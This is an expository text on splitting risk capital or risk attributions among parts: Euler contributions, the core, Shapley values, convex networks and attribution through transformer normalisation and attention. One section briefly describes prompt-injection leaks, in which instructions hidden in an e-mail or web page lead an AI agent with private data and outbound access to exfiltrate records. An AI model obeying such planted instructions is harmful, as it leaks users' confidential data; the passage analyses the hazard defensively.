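Holden is more worried about incentives, and describes how a manager could game the rule by promising to give money away. In the example above, suppose the manager of the first loan promises 101 to charity whenever it defaults, so that a default loses 301 instead of 200. Value-at-Risk would rise to 300, and the rule would allocate all of it to the second loan, so the first manager would escape the whole charge despite making the bank worse off.

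### Why no rule can satisfy every fairness condition

Moving to a sub-additive measure does not remove this incentive problem. In *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, Csóka and Pintér (2015) prove that no rule can always stay in the core and satisfy strong monotonicity, even if the firm uses a coherent risk measure such as expected shortfall. Strong monotonicity requires that a division's charge not rise if its stand-alone risk and the risk it adds to every group of other divisions each fall or stay the same.

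In one example of the conflict for the Euler rule, a firm uses expected shortfall over the worst half of four equally likely cases, and part A's loss in the third case rises from 0 to 1.

| Case | A before | A after | B | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the change, the first and second cases are the worst two, and A's charge is its average loss in them, which is 2. After the change, the third case replaces the first, and A's charge falls to 0.5. Yet A has become riskier by every whole-part measure, with its stand-alone risk rising from 2 to 2.5 and its removal effect from 0.25 to 0.5. B has not changed, but its charge rises from 2.5 to 4.25.

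Csóka and Pintér prove that no allocation rule can be strongly monotonic and always in the core. If a rule were both, averaging it over every way of relabelling the divisions would give a rule that was still both and also treated identical divisions equally. They show that only the Shapley value combines equal treatment, strong monotonicity and full allocation, so the averaged rule would have to be the Shapley value, which is not always in the core.

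They demonstrate this last step with three divisions, measuring risk as the largest possible loss. In the worst case, each division alone breaks even, as do the first and third together, while the second combined with either or both of the others gains 1. The Shapley value splits the three divisions' guaranteed joint gain into 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, respectively. The first two receive 5/6 between them, although they could secure 1 without the third. The only core allocation gives the entire gain to the second division.

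Under a sub-additive risk measure, the Shapley value never charges a single module more than its stand-alone risk. Kromer and Overbeck point out that removing a module from a group then lowers the group's risk by at most the module's stand-alone risk. This holds for groups of every size, so it also holds for the Shapley value, which averages these effects. A group of modules can still be charged more than the risk of that group on its own.

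*Properties of risk capital allocation methods* (Balog, Bátyi and colleagues, 2014) compares practical methods on core membership, equal treatment and strong monotonicity. Csóka and Pintér's theorem implies that no method can have all three, so a firm has to choose among them. The core is the better choice if the units could leave, and strong monotonicity is better if their managers can influence the losses they report. Csóka and Pintér also give an example in which the core conflicts with even the simpler requirement that a better stand-alone result should never raise a division's charge.

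### A hazard that needs two modules

So far the parts' losses have simply added up, and only the risk measure could break sub-additivity. A learned aggregate can break it before any risk measure comes into play. Suppose one AI agent can collect up to *a* gigabytes of confidential records a day, and another can send up to *b* gigabytes out of the company. At most min(a, b) gigabytes can leak. A network can compute this exactly, without biases, as

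min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Attacks that hide instructions in an e-mail or on a web page often depend on a combination like this, in which a system reads text from strangers, has access to private data and can send data out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the private data from leaking.

If a = 2 and b = 3, the ReLU is off and the network outputs 2. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are 1 and 0, so the Euler contributions are 2 and 0. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, which gives the remaining figures.

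| | Collecting agent | Sending agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Euler contribution | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Removal effect | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The contributions sum to the output, so the attribution satisfies completeness. But the collecting agent is allocated 2, although its risk is zero when it operates alone. The order of the three figures is also reversed. The minimum is super-additive, meaning that a combination is at least as risky as the sum of its parts, so every inequality in the earlier argument is reversed.

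Apart from the factor of 100, this is the same function as the Value-at-Risk of two loans that each lose 100 per unit of exposure. A bank can avoid the problem with the loans by switching to expected shortfall, but that does not help here, because if the two agents have capacities of 2 and 3 in every case, the expected shortfall of the leak is still 2.

Another allocation rule would not help either. The charges must sum to 2, but the agents' stand-alone risks sum to 0, so the core is empty and every rule charges at least one agent more than its stand-alone risk. The Shapley value charges each agent 1, which looks fairer but still exceeds both stand-alone risks.

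### Convex networks and their price

A firm can guarantee that no module is charged more than its stand-alone risk by restricting the network to convex functions. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Tasche notes in an appendix that convexity and sub-additivity are equivalent for functions that are homogeneous of degree 1. The restriction is therefore the only way to obtain the guarantee from a network that is homogeneous of degree 1.

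A ReLU network is convex if no weight after the first layer is negative, except that weights applied directly to the original inputs may have either sign. The neurons in the first layer are convex functions of the inputs. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying a ReLU to one, so the output is also convex. The maximum, a + ReLU(b − a), meets this condition, but the minimum, a − ReLU(a − b), does not because its ReLU has a weight of −1.

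The total also depends on the risk measure ρ that the firm applies to the network's output. Let X and Y be two sets of uncertain module figures and F a convex network without biases. In every case, F(X + Y) ≤ F(X) + F(Y). If ρ is monotone, meaning that a loss that is larger in every case never has lower risk, then

ρ(F(X + Y)) ≤ ρ(F(X) + F(Y)) ≤ ρ(F(X)) + ρ(F(Y)).

The second step uses the sub-additivity of ρ. If ρ is also homogeneous of degree 1, the whole calculation from module figures to capital is sub-additive and homogeneous of degree 1, so no Euler contribution can exceed the module's stand-alone risk.

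Expected shortfall meets all these requirements, but standard deviation is not monotone. Suppose the network computes |a − b|, which is convex. The first module outputs 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second always outputs 1. With either module alone, the network's output is always 1, so its standard deviation is zero. With both, the network's output is 0 or 2, and its standard deviation is 1. The expected shortfall over the worst half is 1 for each module alone and 2 for both, which is exactly at the limit.

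The restriction prevents the network from representing a hazard that exists only when modules are active together. Suppose the training data contain four equally common situations: no module active, only the first, only the second, or both. The true risks are 0, 0, 0 and 1. A convex network without biases cannot give the combination a higher figure than the sum of the figures for the two single modules. The fit with the smallest squared error assigns 1/3 to each module alone and 2/3 to both, so it overstates the risk of two modules that are harmless alone and understates the combined risk by a third. If the firm requires a figure of 1 for the combination, the figures for the single modules must sum to at least 1.

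The restriction does allow milder interactions. Consider an aggregate that takes the larger of two figures and adds w times the smaller:

max(a, b) + w × min(a, b) = w(a + b) + (1 − w) max(a, b).

This is convex for w between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5, stand-alone risks of 2 and 3 give a total of 4, which is more than either module alone but less than their sum. With w = 1.5, the total is 6, which exceeds the sum of 5. The Euler contributions are then 3 and 3, so the first module's contribution exceeds its stand-alone risk of 2. A convex network can therefore learn cases where a second module increases the total risk, as long as the total never exceeds the sum of the stand-alone risks.

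Ordinary training does not impose convexity, so a firm that wants the guarantee has to build convexity into the network. Otherwise it can only search for violations, and the number of groups to check grows quickly, reaching about 2.1 million for 21 modules. If a network fits past incidents much better without the convexity restriction, that suggests some combinations of modules may be riskier than the sum of their stand-alone risks.

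### Whether safety charges should respect the limit

The case for the limit is strongest when modules share a reserve. If several companies' agents draw on one pool of capital, a company charged more than its stand-alone need would do better to leave, and the remaining members would lose the benefit of diversification. A core allocation prevents this.

Modules inside one system cannot leave it. Csóka and Pintér mention the same objection for the divisions of a firm, and they answer it with a second reading of the core, in which each group should be charged at least the risk it adds to the rest. That reading makes sense for modules too, but it does not justify the stand-alone limit when hazards arise from combinations of modules. In the leak example, each agent would have to be charged at least 2, for a total of at least 4, although the leak is only 2.

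For such hazards, the incentive to separate is desirable. The two agents pose a risk of 2 together and none apart, so a rule that left them no incentive to separate would remove a reason to disconnect them. A more suitable standard reverses both limits, so that each group's charge is at least its stand-alone risk and at most its removal effect. The Euler rule always meets this standard for a smooth super-additive aggregate of degree 1, by the same proof with the inequalities reversed. The requirement that no group be charged more than its stand-alone risk therefore suits pooled losses but not safety in general. A firm that forces a learned hazard model to satisfy it makes the model wrong for the sake of tidier charges.

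Even where the Euler charges meet the reversed standard, they can be misleading. The sending agent is charged nothing at (2, 3) because a small cut in its capacity leaves the leak at 2, but disconnecting it would prevent the leak. If its capacity fell to 1.9, the leak would be 1.9 and the whole charge would move to the sending agent. The removal effect is the right guide to disconnecting an agent, as it is for a business line that a firm can only keep or drop.

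The stand-alone figures also depend on which other systems are assumed to be present. If the company already has an ordinary e-mail system that can send 1 gigabyte a day, the collecting agent can leak 1 gigabyte without the sending agent. The collecting agent's stand-alone risk is then 1 instead of 0, although the agent has not changed.

A firm could also record the connection between the agents separately. Each agent would be charged its stand-alone risk of zero, and the team that decided to connect them would be charged the 2. This keeps every module within its limit without requiring the network to be convex, and it charges the team whose decision created the hazard. The method is harder to apply when many modules interact, because the firm has to decide which connections caused the excess.

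## Offsets, normalisation and attention: why contributions stop adding up

The example networks in the previous section had no bias terms, so their Euler contributions summed to the output. Most trained networks have biases, and the transformers behind language models also contain normalisation layers and attention. With any of these, a 1 per cent rise in all inputs generally does not raise the output by 1 per cent.

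The local degree is the sum of the products xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ divided by the output F. It is approximately the percentage by which the output rises when every input rises by 1%. It equals 1 everywhere for a function that is homogeneous of degree 1.

### Biases

The neuron ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 2 at the inputs (1, 1). Its derivatives are 2 and 1, so gradient × input gives contributions of 2 and 1, which sum to 3. The local degree is 1.5 because the bias stays at −1 when the inputs are scaled up.

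A ReLU network is still homogeneous of degree 1 in its inputs and biases together. If all of them double, so does every activation in every layer. Euler's theorem therefore gives

F = Σ xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ ∂F/∂bⱼ,

where the second sum covers all the biases. In the example the bias contributes −1, and 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes the same gap in layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass the output back through the network one layer at a time. The total stays constant from layer to layer except for the share that biases and small stabilising constants absorb.

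A firm can report the −1 as a separate item, but if the modules' contributions have to sum to exactly 2, it needs a rule for sharing the offset, such as Integrated Gradients. On the line from zero to (1, 1), the neuron switches on a third of the way along, so the average derivatives are two thirds of 2 and two thirds of 1. The attributions are 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to 2.

This does not work for every offset. With a bias of +1, the neuron outputs 4 at (1, 1) and 1 at zero. Both methods then assign 2 and 1 to the inputs and leave 1 unassigned, because Integrated Gradients splits only the change from the baseline.

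The negative bias also makes the two modules riskier together than apart. The first alone gives an output of 1 and the second alone gives 0, so the charges of 4/3 and 2/3 both exceed the stand-alone outputs. No other split could keep both charges within those outputs, because the total is 2 and the stand-alone outputs sum to 1. The neuron is convex, so the previous section's guarantee for convex networks depends on leaving out the biases.

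Some transformers add another offset to each word's numbers, a vector that encodes the word's position in the text. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that the words' contributions do not sum to the output if the position vectors receive no share. It also constructs a task in which only position matters, so an explanation that ignores position cannot be faithful.

### Normalisation

Normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their overall size. An example is x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²), which equals 0.6 at (3, 4). Its derivatives there are 0.128 and −0.096. Multiplying them by the inputs gives contributions of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero rather than to the output of 0.6.

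The derivatives are correct. Doubling both inputs leaves the output at 0.6, so the function is homogeneous of degree 0. Euler's theorem therefore requires the contributions to sum to zero. If this were a capital formula, a firm could double its business without needing more capital.

Layer normalisation, the version in many transformers, first subtracts the mean of the activations and then divides by √(Var + ε). Var is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculate what this does to gradient × input. Let R(xᵢ) be an activation entering the layer times the derivative of the network's output with respect to it, and R(yᵢ) the same product for an activation leaving the layer. Then

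Σ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var/(Var + ε)) Σ R(yᵢ).

Subtracting the mean preserves the total because that step is homogeneous of degree 1, but the division does not. The factor in brackets equals ε/(Var + ε), so with a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, about 0.001% of the total remains.

Skip connections can carry contributions around a normalisation layer in the middle of a network. But everything in OpenAI's GPT-2 language models passes through one final normalisation layer, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. The Euler contributions to any word's score, calculated just before that layer, therefore sum to almost zero.

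Integrated Gradients does not solve this problem. If the minimal example becomes x₁/√(x₁² + x₂² + ε), its attributions from a baseline of zero sum to 0.6, as completeness requires, but the split depends considerably on ε, even though ε has almost no effect on the output. The attributions are 2.43 and −1.83 with ε = 0.001, and 3.31 and −2.71 with ε = 0.00001. Without ε, the integral does not converge. For the smaller ε, about 85 per cent of the rise from 0 to 0.6 happens in the first thousandth of the path, so a typical approximation with up to 300 evenly spaced gradient evaluations would miss most of it.

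### Attention

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the vectors at different positions. It computes a score for each position, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose there are two inputs, each a single number that also serves as its own score. For inputs of 1 and 0, the weights are 0.731 and 0.269, so the output is 0.731. Gradient × input assigns 0.928 to the first input and nothing to the second.

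The excess of 0.197 arises because raising the first input also raises its weight. It equals the covariance between the scores and the inputs, calculated with the attention weights as probabilities. For a real attention head, Ali and colleagues derive

Σ R(xᵢ) + Σ R(x′ⱼ) = Σ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ.

Here the xᵢ are the vectors the head averages, the x′ⱼ are the vectors at the positions that receive the averages yⱼ, q denotes the scores, and f is the network's output. The factor of 2 appears because each score is a product of two inputs, so raising every input by 1 per cent raises the scores by about 2 per cent. Ali and colleagues assume that the scores and inputs average zero when they state the result, but their general formula gives the same equation without this assumption, because both extra terms in the formula are covariances.

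The scores depend on the vectors being averaged, so the covariance is rarely zero. Attention also has no fixed degree. In the small example, the local degree is 1.27 at (1, 0) and 1.24 at (2, 0).

### Freezing the scale and the weights

Ali and colleagues make the contributions add up again by treating the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants when they compute derivatives, which makes both operations linear. At (3, 4), the normalisation example becomes x₁/5, with contributions of 0.6 and 0. The attention example gives 0.731 and 0. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) confirms that the rule for layer normalisation is gradient × input on a modified model. The resulting contributions are therefore Euler contributions of a different function, which matches the network at the current input but responds differently when the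 input changes.

Ali and colleagues compared the summed contributions with the output for two transformers, one trained on film reviews (SST-2) and one on handwritten digits (MNIST). For the digits, the sums from ordinary gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the output. With the attention weights and normalisation scale frozen, the sums followed the output closely. Ali and colleagues think the biases probably caused the small gaps that remained.

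They also tested the rankings by starting from an empty input, restoring words or image patches from most to least relevant, and measuring how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. The table gives the area under this probability curve, where higher is better. IMDB is another set of film reviews.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.324 |
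| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| Normalisation scale frozen | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.948 |

Freezing the normalisation scale accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On the digits, gradient × input ranked the patches almost as well as the frozen version, even though its totals were badly wrong. A good ranking is therefore weak evidence that the amounts are right.

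Freezing also makes contributions less useful for predicting what happens if a module grows. Raising the second input of the normalisation example by 10%, from 4 to 4.4, lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.563. The Euler contribution of −0.384 predicts 0.562, whereas the frozen contribution of zero predicts no change. As with variance, a firm has to choose between contributions that correctly signal the effect of growth and contributions that sum to the total.

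### Attribution through normalisation since 2025

Researchers still freeze the normalisation scale. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) does so to stop its estimates of components' effects from collapsing. For products of two activations, which have degree 2, it instead uses a "half rule" that halves each contribution so that the two sum to the product.

These conventions can give very different splits. For the product of a = 2 and b = 3, the half rule assigns 3 to each factor, while freezing a assigns all 6 to b, and both splits add up to the product. *Playing the network backward* notes a similar difference between current methods for transformers. Some freeze all attention weights, while AttnLRP also passes contributions back through the softmax and the scores.

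*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) studies image transformers that reduce the resolution in stages. Earlier propagation methods have no rules for some of the layers in these networks, so their users have to apply ordinary gradients there. In five such networks, the total of the contributions either collapsed to exactly zero or grew several times too large. The resulting maps still passed a common test of whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, because a map that sums to zero still has a highest pixel. On pictures with large central objects, a fixed blob in the middle also passes.

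Nishankar and colleagues' own method sorts the network's operations into four types and gives each type a rule that preserves the total. They argue that evaluators should check the total directly. This check is sensible but not sufficient, since the accountant who allocated all 50 million to one insurance line would also pass it, so it helps that they also compare their attributions with Shapley values.

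### Networks without normalisation

Baroni and colleagues compared frozen contributions with removal effects in GPT-2 Small. They calculated each attention head's contribution to the correct next word's score with the final normalisation scale frozen. They then subtracted the head's output just before the final normalisation, recalculated the scale and recorded the change in the score. On average, the two figures differed by 49 per cent of the average size of the change.

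They then removed normalisation from the GPT-2 models, replacing the scale with a constant in one layer at a time and retraining briefly after each step. The discrepancy fell to zero, as it must when the last step is linear. On filtered text, the four models' average prediction loss was only about 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with normalisation. But on unfiltered text, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Such rare failures would matter in a risk model because its capital figure depends on the worst cases.

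Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing any component of the network, was not noticeably more accurate in the models without normalisation. These models still contain attention, biases and other non-linear functions.

Other researchers train transformers without normalisation from the start. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalisation layer with γ tanh(αx) + β. The S-shaped tanh limits extreme values, and α, β and γ are learned. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched for a better function and found erf(αx + s), another S-shaped curve. The erf version outperformed both layer normalisation and the tanh version in tasks including image recognition, speech and DNA modelling.

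Both functions act on each activation separately, so one activation no longer changes the scale of the others. But neither is homogeneous of degree 1. The local degree of tanh(x), for example, falls from 0.99 at x = 0.1 to 0.15 at x = 2. The shift s in the erf function is also a new offset, unlike β, which ordinary normalisation layers already include. The constant scale used by Baroni and colleagues is better for allocation because it makes the step linear.

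### Adding policies instead of scaling losses

Insurers face a similar problem even without a neural network. The Euler rule assumes that when a line of business grows by a tenth, every loss in it grows by a tenth, but an insurer usually grows by selling more policies, whose claims are partly independent. Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2016) model this kind of growth in *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation*.

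If all policies are independent, a line's variance is proportional to its number of policies. For the two insurance lines with standard deviations of 3 and 4, let w₁ and w₂ be the number of policies as a multiple of today's number. The total standard deviation is then √(9w₁ + 16w₂). It equals 5 today, but doubling both lines raises it only to about 7.07. Today's derivatives are 0.9 and 1.6, which sum to 2.5, half the total, because the function is homogeneous of degree 1/2.

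In practice, insurers often apply the Euler rule to the linearised version, √(9w₁² + 16w₂²), which gives contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. This formula describes an insurer that takes a share of every policy, as in some reinsurance contracts, instead of a smaller number of whole policies. Freezing a network's scale is a similar linearisation because it replaces the true function with a simpler one that has the same value at the current point.

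Boonen and colleagues prove that the linearised split lies in the core of the true problem, even with fractional groups. They first compare holding some of a line's policies with holding a share of every policy in it. Half of the first line's policies have a standard deviation of √4.5, or about 2.12, whereas a half share of every policy has 1.5. The expected loss is the same, but the half share is less risky because it is spread over all the policies. The linearised risk of a partial portfolio therefore never exceeds its true risk.

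The second step applies the previous section's result to the linearised function. This function is sub-additive and homogeneous of degree 1, so no group's Euler charge exceeds its linearised risk, and hence none exceeds its true risk. The proof also covers shocks that hit all policies in a line at once. It requires a sub-additive risk measure under which the less spread-out of two losses with the same mean is never riskier. Standard deviation and expected shortfall qualify, but Value-at-Risk does not, and the core can be empty when it is used.

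With √(9w₁ + 16w₂), the linearised split is no longer the only one in the core. The core now contains any split of the 5 that charges the first line between 1 and 3, including the Shapley split of 2 and 3. In the previous section, the Shapley split overcharged a group made up of the first line and 85 per cent of the second. If the 85 per cent is a share of the second line's policies, the group's standard deviation is about 4.75. This is more than its charge of 4.55, so the Shapley split no longer overcharges it.

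### Dividing by the degree

*Risk contributions of lambda quantiles* (Ince, Peri and Pesenti, 2022) proposes a generalised Euler rule that divides each contribution by the function's degree. For √(9w₁ + 16w₂), dividing 0.9 and 1.6 by 1/2 gives 1.8 and 3.2, which happens to match the linearised split.

They developed the rule for lambda quantiles, a version of Value-at-Risk whose confidence level depends on the size of the loss. For example, a firm might require larger losses to be rarer. As its portfolio grows, its losses grow and the required confidence level rises, so the risk increases more than proportionally. For a linear portfolio, the degree is f/(f − Λ′), where f is the probability density of the portfolio's result at the quantile and Λ′ is the slope of the function that sets the confidence level.

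Suppose f is 0.02 and Λ′ is 0.005, so the degree is 4/3. If two parts lose 6 and 3 million on average in the scenarios at the quantile, their Euler contributions are 8 and 4 million, which sum to 12 million instead of 9 million. Dividing each contribution by 4/3 gives 6 and 3 million again. The generalised rule therefore gives the same result as the usual Value-at-Risk formula at the confidence level set by the lambda function.

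Ince and colleagues allow the degree to vary with the portfolio. Every smooth function with a non-zero total has a local degree, and dividing the contributions by this degree makes them add up to the total almost anywhere. The table applies this to the earlier examples.

| Function | Point | Total | Contributions | Local degree | Contributions after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 and 0.67 |
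| Attention example | (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.928 and 0 | 1.27 | 0.731 and 0 |
| √(9w₁ + 16w₂) | (1, 1) | 5 | 0.9 and 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 and 3.2 |
| x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.384 and −0.384 | 0 | Undefined |

The rule is useless for normalisation. Adding ε = 0.00001 under the square root makes the division possible, but gives contributions of roughly 960,000 and −960,000.

The generalised rule has an advantage over linearisation when the degree is not close to zero. It divides every derivative by the same number, so it still shows which parts earn more for each unit of capital they add. Linearised charges do not always show how to raise profit while keeping capital fixed, although Boonen and colleagues state that theirs do.

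Suppose the first line consists of independent policies and the second has losses that all rise and fall together, so capital is √(w₁ + w₂²), or 1.41 today. The linearised charges are 0.71 each. If the lines earn 1 and 1.5, their returns appear to be 141 and 212 per cent, compared with 177 per cent for the firm. Shrinking the first line to expand the second would nevertheless reduce profit. To keep capital constant, the firm has to give up 2 per cent of the first line for each 1 per cent it adds to the second, which loses 0.02 of profit and gains 0.015. The generalised Euler charges of 0.47 and 0.94 give returns of 212 and 159 per cent, which correctly rank the first line higher.

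### When the Aumann–Shapley rule leaves the core

The Aumann–Shapley rule also produces contributions that add up to the total when the degree is not 1. For √(9w₁ + 16w₂), it again gives 1.8 and 3.2. Boonen and colleagues prove that the resulting allocation is in the core if the capital function is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs above the graph. They also give an example in which the allocation is outside the core.

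In their example, the first line's risk comes mostly from independent policies and the second line's mostly from a common shock. Capital is √(0.1w₁ + 0.01w₂ + 0.01w₁² + w₂²), which equals 1.058 at today's weights of w₁ = w₂ = 1. The Aumann–Shapley rule allocates 0.190 to the first line and 0.868 to the second, while the linearised Euler rule allocates 0.104 and 0.954. A group made up of the first line and half of the second has a risk of 0.604. The Aumann–Shapley rule allocates it 0.624, so it would be better off alone. The linearised rule allocates it 0.581, which is less than its risk alone.

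The Aumann–Shapley rule averages derivatives over smaller versions of the firm, where chance variation between independent policies makes up more of the risk. It therefore charges the first line too much for a firm of today's size.

If risk grows more than proportionally with scale, no rule can stay in the core with fractional groups. Under the exponential risk measure from earlier, the two lines have a total risk of 5, but halving every exposure cuts the risk to 1.25. Any split that sums to 5 charges this half-size portfolio 2.5, which is twice its risk. Tsanakas discusses how such risk measures affect portfolio stability.

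### Frozen networks and the core

There appears to be no published counterpart of Boonen and colleagues' theorem for networks with frozen normalisation, but a limited one is easy to derive. For example, the function (x₁ + x₂)/√(x₁² + x₂²) equals 1.4 at (3, 4), and freezing the denominator at 5 gives contributions of 0.6 and 0.8. If a group holds only some of the inputs, its true denominator is at most 5, so its frozen contribution never exceeds its stand-alone output. The split therefore lies in the core.

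The same argument works for any function of this form if no term in the numerator is negative, but it can fail if one is. For example, (x₁ − x₂)/√(x₁² + x₂²) equals 0.2 at (4, 3), with frozen contributions of 0.8 and −0.6. The second module would have −1 alone, so it gets a smaller credit in the combination. The argument also does not cover layer normalisation, because after the mean is subtracted, shrinking one activation can increase the scale. RMSNorm, a common alternative, avoids this particular problem because it does not subtract the mean.

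For attention, the core can be empty. In the example at (1, 0), any split of the 0.731 charges 0.658 to a version of the whole with both inputs at 90 per cent. This is more than the head's output at those inputs, which is 0.640.

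## Kinks and jumps: what replaces the gradient

Offsets and normalisation can stop contributions from adding up even when the gradient exists. The gradient does not exist at a kink, where the slope changes abruptly, or at a jump, where the value changes abruptly. A set of slopes can replace the gradient at a kink, but no slope describes the total at a jump, so a firm that still needs to split the total there has to compare whole combinations of modules.

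### The Clarke set

Suppose two modules output w₁ and w₂, and the total is the larger of the two. The gradient is (1, 0) when w₁ is larger and (0, 1) when w₂ is larger. At (1, 1) the function has a kink. Raising w₁ by 1 per cent raises the total by 0.01, but lowering it by 1 per cent leaves the total at 1, so no single slope fits both changes.

The Clarke set at a kink contains all limits of gradients at nearby points, where gradients exist, as those points approach the kink, together with all weighted averages of those limits. In the example, it consists of the vectors (λ, 1 − λ) with λ between 0 and 1. For a single ReLU at zero, it is the interval from 0 to 1, as *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) explains. The definition requires slopes to stay bounded near the point, which excludes jumps and functions such as √x at zero, whose slope grows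 without limit.

If the total is homogeneous of degree 1, every element of the Clarke set gives full allocation. Sui and Tang prove this from Euler's theorem. At each nearby smooth point, the exposures times the derivatives sum to the total. Both sides of this equation converge as the points approach the kink, so the limiting gradients satisfy it too, and so does any weighted average of them. In the example, the contributions are λ and 1 − λ, so the split depends on the choice of λ but the sum is always 1.

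The ambiguity can be large. Sui and Tang give an example using SPAN, a formula that the exchange operator CME uses to set margin, the deposit that traders must post. Their invented portfolio of three futures contracts needs a margin of 252. The formula gives a credit for offsetting positions in two commodities, and the smaller position limits the credit. Here the two positions are equal, and the contracts' contributions are −56, 108 and 200 if one position sets the limit, or 400, −120 and −28 if the other does. Both sets sum to 252, but the first contract's contribution is a credit in one set and more than the whole margin in the other. Neither set shows that slightly reducing any one of the three contracts would raise the margin.

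### Three rules for two trades

Sui and Tang compare the main allocation methods on two trades, each with an exposure of 1, under three capital rules:

- a kink: max(w₁, w₂)
- a fixed offset: max(2 + w₁ + w₂, 1 + 3w₁ + 2w₂)
- a conditional switch: w₁ + w₂ if w₁ is less than w₂, and 2w₁ + w₂ otherwise

In the table, the path integral is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

| | Kink | Fixed offset | Conditional switch |
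|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Total without any trades | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Euler contributions | λ and 1 − λ | 3 and 2 | None |
| Path integral | 1/2 and 1/2, by convention | 7/3 and 5/3 | None |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 5/2 and 3/2 | 2 and 1 |
| Removal effects | 0 and 0 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 |

Under the first rule, removing either trade saves no capital, because the other trade alone needs the same amount. The path integral needs a convention because the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the same function to show that Integrated Gradients does not always exist. Choosing the shortest vector in the Clarke set, (1/2, 1/2), at every point gives the equal split.

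Under the second rule, the second formula applies at (1, 1), so the gradient is (3, 2). The Euler contributions sum to 5 rather than 6 because they leave out that formula's constant of 1. Along the path from zero, the first formula is larger for the first third and the second is larger for the rest, so the first trade's average derivative is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 7/3. The path integral and the Shapley value split only the rise from 2 at zero to 6 at (1, 1).

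The third rule adds a surcharge equal to the first trade's size once that trade is at least as large as the second. The total is homogeneous of degree 1, but with w₂ = 1 it jumps from 2 to 3 when w₁ reaches 1. Every point on the path from zero to (1, 1) lies on the jump, so none has a Clarke set. The Shapley value uses only the totals for the four combinations of trades, which are 0 for neither, 2 for the first alone, 1 for the second alone and 3 for both.

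These Shapley charges add up to the total, but they are a poor guide to the effect of small changes. If the firm raises the second trade by 1 per cent, the surcharge disappears and the total falls from 3 to 2.01. A manager who saw only the second trade's charge of 1 would expect the total to rise by 0.01.

### Eleven regulatory frameworks

Real capital rules contain all three features. The table gives Sui and Tang's findings on whether each method's contributions add up in the eleven frameworks they examined. "Restricted" means that the contributions add up only for some portfolios.

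| Framework | Euler | Path integral | Shapley | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel internal models for market risk | Full | Full | Full | Kinks |
| Expected shortfall or Value-at-Risk from a list of scenarios | Full | Full | Full | Kinks |
| SPAN margin for futures and options | Full | Full | Full | Kinks |
| Basel capital for credit valuation adjustments | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Square roots with infinite slope |
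| Basel standardised approach for market risk | Fails | Fails | Restricted | Jumps at switches |
| SIMM margin for privately traded derivatives | Fails | Restricted | Restricted | Surcharge on concentrated positions |
| Basel output floor | Fails | Full | Full | Fixed amounts from other businesses |
| Basel standardised approach for counterparty risk | Fails | Restricted | Full | Fixed collateral |
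| Valuation adjustments for collateralised derivatives | Fails | Full | Full | Fixed collateral thresholds |
| Solvency II standard formula | Fails | Restricted | Full | Fixed benefit and tax pools |
| Basel interest-rate risk in the banking book | Fails | Full | Full | Cap on early loan repayments |

Kinks alone never cause an Euler failure. Most of the seven failures come from fixed amounts, and the gap between the total and the sum of the contributions varies greatly. In Sui and Tang's Solvency II example, the total is about 30.5 and the sum differs from it by 0.75, or 2.5 per cent. In their SIMM example, the position is four times the size at which the concentration surcharge begins, and the contributions sum to 25 when the total is 17.

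The Basel standardised approach for market risk is the only case where both the Euler rule and the path integral fail. It calculates losses for an upward and a downward shock, then uses the worse direction in the rest of the calculation. In the counterexample, the two directions tie, and an arbitrarily small change in one position raises capital from 1.80 to 1.94, about 7 per cent.

A rule "fails" if it has even one family of counterexamples. As with variance, contributions that don't add up to the total can still give the right signals about growth wherever the rule is smooth. Sui and Tang also limit their findings to their own mathematical versions of the rules, which rely on assumptions for details such as some correlation tables.

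### Five questions about one total

The kink example gave three different answers for the same trades, and none of them is wrong. Sui and Tang distinguish five questions that a firm might ask about a total: how it responds to a small change today, how much it would fall without a particular trade, how to divide it in the accounts, which past and present positions produced it, and which possible hedge would lower it most.

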